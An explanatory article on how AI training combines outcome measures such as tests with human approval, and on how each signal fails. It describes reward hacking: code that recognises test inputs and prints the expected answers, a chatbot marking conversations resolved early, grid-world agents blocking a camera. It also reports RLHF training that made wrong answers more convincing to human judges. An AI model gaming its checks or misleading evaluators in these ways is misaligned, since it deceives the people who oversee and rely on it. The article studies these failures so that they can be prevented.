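# Combining objective outcome measures with human approval in AI reward specifications

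## Reward specifications and their two kinds of signal

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. The system acts, a rule called the *reward specification* assigns the action a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward specification matters because, at this stage of training, it is the algorithm's only source of information about what the designer wants.

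A reward specification can use two kinds of signal. An *outcome measure* is based on results rather than anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests, whether a proof checks, or what mark a pupil gets in an exam. *Approval* is a person's favourable judgement of an action or result, or a model's prediction of that judgement. Either signal can be favourable when the system has done no good, or unfavourable when it has. Because the two tend to fail in different cases, designers combine them, and then have to decide what to do when they disagree. Philosophers have a similar dispute about well-being. Some hold that a thing benefits a person only if it is both worthwhile in itself and something the person cares about, while others think that one of the two can be enough.

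### How a reward changes a system

For a thermostat learning when to heat a room, the *state* is the room's temperature, the *action* is switching the heater on or off, and the reward is higher the closer the room stays to the chosen temperature. A *policy* is a way of picking an action in each state, and the goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward.

For a language model, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. A thermostat's reward adds up over hours, but many methods for language models treat each prompt as a separate problem with one response and one reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. This makes the mathematics easier, but whatever happens after the response goes unscored unless the designer finds a way to measure it.

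Suppose a model writes eight responses to one maths question and three are correct. Those three score 1, the other five score 0, and the average is 0.375. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each response's score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine what it writes) to make the three correct responses more probable and the other five less probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this algorithm to train the specialist models behind its V4 series, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

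The algorithm uses only the scores, so it reinforces all three correct responses equally, even if one of them reached its answer by a lucky mistake.

### Rewards from a checker

The most direct way to use an outcome measure is to write a program that inspects the response. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released language models, gave this method its current name: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The checker pays a fixed amount for a correct response and nothing for any other:

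$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the response is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response and *α* is the size of the reward. The Tulu team set *α* to 10. With *α* at 1, the checker returns 1 or 0.

The definition of "correct" depends on the task. For school-level word problems, the Tulu team's program took the last number in the response and compared it with the answer key. For prompts with a checkable constraint, such as using a certain word a set number of times, the team had a small function for each type of constraint. In all, the team collected roughly 30,000 prompts with checkers. For code, the usual checker runs the generated program against unit tests, which are short scripts that compare the program's output with the expected output.

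The training objective is then:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and "max over *θ*" means that training searches for the parameters that make the rest of the expression as large as possible.
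- *π<sub>θ</sub>*(· | *x*) is the policy: the probability that a model with those parameters gives to each possible response to prompt *x*.
- 𝔼 is an average, first over prompts *x* drawn from the training set 𝒟, then over responses *y* drawn from the policy.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It compares the model in training with *π*<sub>ref</sub>, a frozen copy from before this stage.
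- *β* sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement.

Without the penalty, and with *α* at 1, the whole expression reduces to the share of prompts that the model answers correctly.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on this kind of training, points out that checkers cost almost nothing to run, return the same score every time, and are not swayed by flattery. It recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible. But most of what people ask of a chatbot cannot easily be made checkable. No program can settle whether a condolence letter is tactful or a meal plan is sensible, and skill at checkable tasks does not carry over to other tasks as well as one might hope. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) found that openly available models that had learned to reason from mathematics checkers did worse than ordinary chat models on WildBench,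 a test built from varied user requests.

Even where a checker exists, someone still has to decide what else to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and code, where knowing that an answer is right doesn't settle how much correctness should count relative to style, consistency or length.

### Rewards from human judgement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older of the two methods, is based on the observation that people find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. When asked who the South African president was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source because political positions change. The person comparing the two responses preferred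 the second.

The preference label records only which response won. That response might have won because it was right, because it was candid about its limits, or just because it was longer and sounded more careful. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises this as a general problem with preference data, noting that the most popular comment on some internet forums is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct.

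No company can ask a person to judge each of the millions of responses that a model writes during training. Developers therefore collect a limited set of comparisons and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, *r*(*x*, *y*). The standard way of linking scores to comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952:

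$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that a person prefers response *y<sub>w</sub>* to response *y<sub>l</sub>* depends only on the gap between their scores, which the function *σ* converts into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

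Comparisons determine how far apart two responses' scores are but not where zero lies, because adding 100 to every score changes none of the gaps. Wang and colleagues observe that a score of −14.5 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. This matters when designers combine the signals, because a checker's 1 means "correct" but a reward model's output has no built-in threshold between approved and disapproved, and a designer who wants one has to set it.

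With the reward model in hand, the training objective is the earlier one with *r* in place of *v*:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The other symbols keep their meaning. The penalty matters more here because the reward model is only an estimate, and it is least reliable for responses unlike those that people compared. Liu and colleagues warn that without some restraint, the policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

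Practice has moved on from this textbook version. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* reports dropping the conventional reward model. Instead, the model being trained grades responses against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and its developers needed only a small number of human annotations. Such a grade is still a form of approval, since it comes from a judgement of quality rather than a measured result. But the human role is now fairly indirect, because a person chose the criteria and a model does nearly all of the judging.

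Most developers of general-purpose models now use both kinds of signal. DeepSeek's R1 is a well-documented example. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes two phases of R1's reinforcement learning. The first used only rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks, and a later one kept those rewards for reasoning and added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety.

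### Goodhart's law

Both signals are *proxies*, measurable quantities that take the place of the designer's real aim. A developer who wants software that works measures whether it passes the tests, and one who wants to help people measures whether they like the answer. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

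Designers choose a proxy because it has correlated with their aim in the behaviour they have seen so far. Training then searches for behaviour that scores higher, including behaviour nobody had seen when they chose the proxy, and this new behaviour can score well without serving the aim.

*Proxy gaming*, which many researchers call "reward hacking", means raising the proxy without achieving what it stands for. Take a customer-service chatbot that earns a reward for every conversation marked "resolved" within five minutes. It can raise its score by solving problems faster or by marking conversations as resolved while the customer is still typing. If the second method works more often, training will reinforce it. This can happen without any intent on the chatbot's part.

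Drift can also be less blatant than this. In the final runs of *Tulu 3*, training on rewards from checkers raised the smaller model's score on school-level maths problems from 84.3 to 87.6, while its average on six safety tests, which the reward did not measure, fell from 87.2 to 85.5. That drop is small and may be partly noise. But in the team's preliminary experiments, models that moved further from their starting point typically scored worse on average across the full set of evaluations, which the team called overoptimisation. Rewarding approval can cause a similar problem, and the most familiar example is flattery of the user.

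### Four cases

If each signal is either good or bad, there are four possible combinations. The table gives two examples of each, one from a tutoring app and one from a coding assistant. For the tutoring app, the outcome measure is an exam mark and the approval is the pupil's rating. For the coding assistant, they are tests and a developer's review.

| Case | Tutoring app | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
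| Succeeded and approved | The pupil's mark goes up, and the pupil rates the lessons highly. | The tests pass, and the developer accepts the change. |
| Succeeded only | The mark goes up after weeks of drill, which the pupil rates poorly. | The tests pass because the new code recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. The developer reads it and rejects it. |
| Approved only | The pupil rates the lessons highly and starts reading about the subject for fun. The mark does not move. | The developer accepts a change that comes with a confident explanation. Two tests fail, because the bug is still there. |
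| Neither | The mark does not move, and the pupil gives up on the app. | The tests fail, and the developer rejects the change. |

"Succeeded" in the table means only that the outcome measure came out well. Neither signal establishes whether anyone benefited. Both signals can be wrong at once, so even the first and last rows are not fully reliable, but a designer can reasonably reward the first and withhold reward from the last.

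The middle rows are harder because each contains both beneficial and non-beneficial outcomes. Under "succeeded only", the drilled pupil has probably gained something, but the developer with the rigged code has gained nothing. Under "approved only", the unfixed bug is plainly a failure, but a pupil who has come to enjoy a subject may well be better off, whatever the exam result. A reward specification that receives only two yes-or-no signals cannot distinguish the drill from the rigged code. Rewarding both leads to a *false acceptance*, which means rewarding an outcome that is not beneficial, and rewarding neither leads to a *false rejection*, which means withholding reward from a beneficial one. More detailed signals would distinguish some of these cases, though they have drawbacks, and a designer can also choose which error to risk.

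Training complicates that choice because it shifts behaviour towards whatever earns reward most easily, which changes the mix of outcomes in each row. If recognising test inputs is easier than repairing the program, a coding assistant will produce more and more rigged code once "succeeded only" earns reward. A row that was mostly harmless at the start of training may be mostly rigged code by the end.

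How to treat the two mixed cases depends partly on how often each signal fails and how badly a system under training will exploit the failures, which are empirical questions. It also depends on what counts as a benefit: whether a better mark did any good for a pupil who hated every lesson and cares nothing for the result, and whether lessons the pupil loved did any good if they produced no measurable gain.

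## What outcome measures get wrong

Software tests are a convenient outcome measure to study because engineers can read the code and judge whether the test result was right. Tests can pass broken code and reject working code. They also don't cover anything nobody wrote a test for, such as whether the code is readable or whether the change altered unrelated files.

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a standard set of problems) that developers long used to compare coding models. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as an *issue*, a report of a bug or missing feature, which a programmer later resolved with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the project's code. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch must then pass two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on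 the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, while the other checks that everything else still works.

SWE-bench Verified is an evaluation, not a training reward, but training rewards for code usually also rely on unit tests and can have the same errors.

### Correct work that tests reject

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and keeping 500 that seemed fair. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score at about 81%, and it was unclear whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

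In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The original programmer had put part of the solution in a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

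The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, and unfair tests are probably more common among those. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark if the other 362 are all sound. Even 16% is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated earlier.

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found less of this problem. METR asked maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 31 AI-written patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. This conflicts less with OpenAI's finding than it appears to, because OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a problem's tests could reject a correct solution, whereas METR's maintainers judged particular failed patches. A patch can fail an unfair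 test and still be wrong. METR's sample of 27 issues is also small.

A test that requires the name `get_annotation` would do some harm in training. If all eight responses in a group fail it, they all score 0, so none is above the average and the algorithm learns nothing from them, including the correct ones. If one response happens to use that name, the algorithm reinforces it and makes the other seven less likely, though they may be just as good.

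A model may also have memorized a name that the tests require. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, the version of the software that had introduced it. A reward based on tests like these would partly reward remembering the original fix.

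### Bad work that tests pass

OpenAI first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Many of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, as before. Others had tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers chose this problem most often for 9.4% of the tasks, while an AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

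Tests that are too lax are easier to overlook than tests that are too strict, because wrong solutions pass and leave no puzzling failures to investigate. OpenAI's first audit looked at problems that a model had often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding lax tests.

METR studied AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The 296 AI-written patches, including 31 that had failed the tests, came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% acceptance as a full score, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%.

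Even with that adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. METR got much the same result with a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some patches were plain false acceptances because they did not fix the issue, or fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and whether a reward should count these as failures depends on what the designer wants. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without doing the job.

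This comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, which had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human contributors normally can. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The changes were also small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines. An earlier METR comparison used changes averaging over 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the changes.

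### Quality that tests ignore

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision to accept or refuse a change. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues explain how it works. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what they would require before merging a solution. Some of the requirements are ordinary tests. Others cover things that ordinary tests miss:

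- A scope check limits which files the change may touch and how many lines it may alter.
- A second check runs the agent's own new tests on the original, broken code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on broken code has not detected the bug.
- A language model reads the change and grades its style and design.

FrontierCode also has a remedy for the `get_annotation` problem. On open-ended tasks, a language model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, so a correct solution does not fail because of its naming.

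Output tests cannot detect some faults in code. In one task, the agent had to route every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, the remaining lines will still go to the error stream. The maintainer had made routing every warning through the function a blocking requirement, and a solution that misses any blocking requirement scores zero.

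The current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October. It has 43% more blocking requirements and puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, the agent should find and fix both. At release, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. These are weighted scores across many requirements, so they do not mean that Opus 5.5 solved 45.5% of the tasks. They also do not isolate readability or scope, because the new tasks involve larger changes and stricter tests of correctness.

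FrontierCode is no longer a pure outcome measure, because it includes a language model's grade for style, which is a form of approval. Past approval by maintainers was also an imperfect guide. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had merged. Cognition's reviewers often found edge cases in the merged code, and in one case an AI agent auditing the tasks found a security vulnerability in it.

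### Why training makes the errors worse

An audit measures how often test results are wrong for the code that models write today, but training on those tests changes the code, so the error rate may change too. METR saw a hint of this, with pass rates on the tests rising about 10 percentage points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers. The estimate is shaky, and the difference is not statistically significant if one counts only models that were the best available at their release.

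The effect is much clearer in Camera Dropbox, a toy grid world where an agent can block a camera and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the original experiment's data that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a reward-hacking rate of 91.5%. The agent did the job as intended only 7.7% of the time.

The theory behind such results predates today's coding agents. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a proxy goes wrong, all of which can affect software tests.

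*Regressional* failure happens when the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A high score on such a proxy reflects both quality and luck. If both follow bell curves and contribute equally to the variation in scores, a program that scores 10 points above average has an expected quality only 5 points above average. This is disappointing but fairly harmless, because the program is still expected to be better than average.

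*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range where it correlates with the intended goal. Among programs that engineers normally write, the faster ones may well be better designed, but a system that pursues speed far enough will start deleting the error checks. This kind of failure is harder to anticipate because it doesn't show up in ordinary cases.

*Causal* failure occurs when a proxy correlates with the goal, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. For example, careful teams write many tests and good code, but a model rewarded for the number of tests it writes will produce many tests, most of them trivial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the equivalent for chatbots. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

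*Adversarial* failure occurs when the system manipulates the proxy, as with code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this failure as unlikely to appear in its experiments, because its models were not powerful enough for such strategies. That limit is no longer reassuring, because an agent that can find a security hole in code that maintainers have already merged can probably find a hole in a set of tests.

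The harm from optimising a proxy depends on the size of its worst errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the proxy further is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that the difference depends on how often there are very large gaps between the proxy and the goal. If such errors are extremely rare, the highest-scoring behaviour is still mostly good, but if they are not rare enough, the highest scores come mainly from errors. A single loophole that gives full marks to worthless code is therefore more worrying for a designer than many tests that are each slightly off.

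### Attributes left out of the reward

A reward can cause a Goodhart failure just by leaving something out, even if there is no loophole to exploit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine a reward that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for shared resources, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. If the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value.

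Suppose an attribute missing from the reward is still above its minimum. The machine can lower it without reducing its reward and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes. This increases the reward, so the machine has not finished optimising until every missing attribute is at its minimum.

Here is an example with two attributes. A coding assistant's work has a level of correctness, *c*, and a level of readability, *r*, neither of which can go below zero. The effort needed for each grows with the square of its level, and the assistant has 100 units of effort in total:

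$$c^2 + r^2 \le 100$$

The developer values correctness (*c*) and readability (*r*) equally and wants to maximize *c* + *r*, but the tests measure only *c*. Suppose the assistant starts by writing very readable code that often fails, and training gradually shifts its effort towards whatever raises the test score.

| Stage of training | Correctness (rewarded) | Readability (not rewarded) | Value to the developer |
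|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Early | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Best point | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Later | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Late | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| End | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first the developer benefits, as correctness rises 3.2 points while readability falls 1.6. Later, readability falls another 2.8 points while correctness rises only 0.4, and the final code is worse than what the assistant wrote before training. The test score rises throughout. If the reward had included both attributes, training would have stopped with each at 7.1.

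Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the same sort of budget to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total across all four eventually falls below its starting value, whichever two the designers put in the reward.

In the coding example, the damage stops at 10 because readability can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the damage can be greater when attributes can fall further. If each further gain in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources, and at least one missing attribute has a low enough minimum, continued optimisation will eventually push the person's total below any given level. This holds for any optimisation method.

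These results assume that attributes compete for resources and that optimisation never stops, and it is unclear how closely real coding models fit those assumptions. Readable code is often easier to get right, in which case readability and correctness don't compete. METR found that the main improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, so quality has not simply collapsed as test scores have risen, though Anthropic may have rewarded quality in other ways. The theory also suggests preventing the machine from altering the attributes missing from the proxy, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. FrontierCode does roughly this for the rest of the codebase by limiting which files an agent may touch.

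Adding terms to a reward can also backfire. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes an agent that has to pass through an intermediate state, at a cost of 1, to reach a goal worth a large amount *M*. After reaching the goal, it returns to the start, where it usually waits a long time before it can move on again. Suppose the designer gives partial credit of *M*/20 for being in the intermediate state. If *M* is large and the wait is long enough, the agent earns the most reward by staying in that state forever. It collects the credit at every step while the designer loses 1 each time, which is the worst possible average result for the designer.

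### When a proxy cannot be gamed

If almost any proxy can go wrong, it is natural to ask which ones cannot. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal answer. Write *J*<sub>1</sub>(*π*) for the true reward that a policy *π* earns on average, and *J*<sub>2</sub>(*π*) for the proxy reward it earns. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies, *π* and *π′*, such that

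$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, switching from *π′* to *π* raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it never lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (worth 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever one set of rooms scores higher on it than another, that set is worth at least as much.

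The second proxy is safe only because the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If the robot could choose at random whether to clean a room, the proxy would be hackable. Cleaning the attic half the time would score higher on the proxy than always cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 versus 0), even though it is worth less (0.5 versus 1).

The paper's main theorem generalises this. When the available policies include all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function increases in a fixed direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change to a policy raises one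 reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because the same small changes are available among them.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected the conditions. The policies must not all lie on a single line of the map. If they do, any other reward function ranks them in the same order, in the reverse order or all equal, so no proxy is both safe and different. A language model assigns adjustable probabilities to its responses, so the discouraging theorem is more relevant to it.

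As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, the definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the offending policies, so a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition. It starts from a base policy, such as the model before this stage of training, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. If training in the readability example stops at 8 for correctness and 6 for readability, the developer is still better off than at the start, so no hacking has occurred under this definition. If it stops at 10 and 0, the developer is worse off and hacking has occurred. The test score is still rising at both points, so the developer cannot use it to decide when to stop.

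## What human approval gets wrong

People miss things when they judge an output, and the same person can approve of it in one sense and disapprove of it in another. Approval is attractive mainly because people also notice things that nobody thought to measure. For example, a developer who reads the code can see that it has become unreadable, even while the test score is rising.

### What counts as approval

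Suppose a writer asks a chatbot for comments on a short story and gets two reviews, one gushing and one frank. She enjoys the gushing review and gives it a thumbs-up. The next morning she decides that the frank one was more useful and uses it to revise the story.

Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, distinguishes several ways in which people treat things as valuable. The writer's case involves all of them:

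| Way of valuing | What it is | The writer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Picking one thing over another, or being disposed to | She clicks the thumbs-up on the gushing review. |
| Evaluative attitude | A desire, an intention, or a judgement that one thing is better than another | She judges the frank review more useful. |
| Subpersonal representation | A value that the brain has learned to attach to an action or outcome, often without the person's awareness | She has learned that showing the chatbot a draft brings praise, so she keeps doing it. |
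| Disposition to treat something as valuable | For example, a tendency to take pleasure in it | She enjoys the gushing review. |

Most training data on approval consists of choices, such as clicks and comparisons, which people often make in seconds. Developers tend to treat these choices as considered judgements. If people quickly pick gushing replies over plainer ones, this would train a chatbot to gush.

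How people say they feel also depends on when they are asked. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about AI risk, one participant guesses that queueing takes up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of what visitors remember. A survey the next day would therefore produce higher ratings than one that asked visitors every ten minutes. People also predict their own happiness badly, and the same participant recalls evidence that a long commute affects it far more than they expect.

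Butlin considers one possible measure that is more basic than choices and opinions, a person's innate tendency to find certain things rewarding, such as food, company and perhaps progress in learning. His test is whether a life that scored highly on such a measure would be good for the person living it. A life with plenty of food, company and learning might be, but on one theory the brain produces its own reward signals, so direct brain stimulation could produce the same high score. People may also have several conflicting reward functions, or none at all.

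### Reward models that stop tracking approval

Even if a developer settles on one kind of approval, training usually relies on a reward model's prediction of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a system optimises that prediction too hard. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the experiment used a "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. Other reward models learned from the gold model's preferences, and language models then optimised the scores those reward models gave.

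At first the learned score and the gold score rose together. Beyond a certain point, the learned score went on rising while the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple curve describes the gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here *R* is the improvement in the gold score, and *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. The constant *α* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *β* sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset this improvement. If *α* is 3 and *β* is 1, the improvement is 3.0 when *d* is 1, peaks at about 7.4 when *d* is about 7.4, and is almost zero when *d* is 20.

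The same thing happens without a separate reward model. Some newer methods adjust the language model directly from people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fitted their results well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

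Collecting more comparisons does help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the best achievable improvement depends on the number of comparisons, *M*, and on *K*, the amount of divergence that the designer allows:

$$\text{improvement} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The reasoning treats training as a search for the best of many random candidates. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten candidates is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. A hundred times as many candidates gives only about twice the improvement. Adding comparisons has the same diminishing returns because they provide information only about the responses they cover. The formula also suggests how far to let the model drift. If *K* is much smaller than log *M*, the designer wastes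 some of the data, and if it is much larger, the model starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation and log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that it flattens. If the square-root formula is right, doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 would raise the best achievable improvement by less than 3%.

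The slow growth persisted when the team added random noise that changed about a third of the labels. Random mistakes partly cancel out as the data grows, but systematic ones don't, and neither study could detect those because both defined the gold model's judgments as correct. If people consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, more data will only train the reward model to predict that preference more accurately.

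*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is a dialogue whose participants mainly disagree about how much errors in human ratings matter. It starts from a claim by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that perfectly maximising human ratings would be fatal. One participant asks why ratings that are slightly off, in a predictable direction, should be so dangerous. The other replies that slight errors would be fine if they were slight everywhere, but that in some situations people's ratings are nowhere near what they want. The first reasonably replies that ratings reward both looking good and being good, so training should instil some of each. How much of each it instils is an empirical question.

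### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers and real people as judges. In the reading task, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words) and had to choose between two answers to a question and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a program that passed an average of 34 hidden unit tests.

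The team trained the reading model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The other used a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two chatbots.

The team had too little data on human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the judges instead. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

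Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
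|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All outputs that judges got wrong, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All outputs that judges got wrong, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the extra approval came from outputs looking better. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

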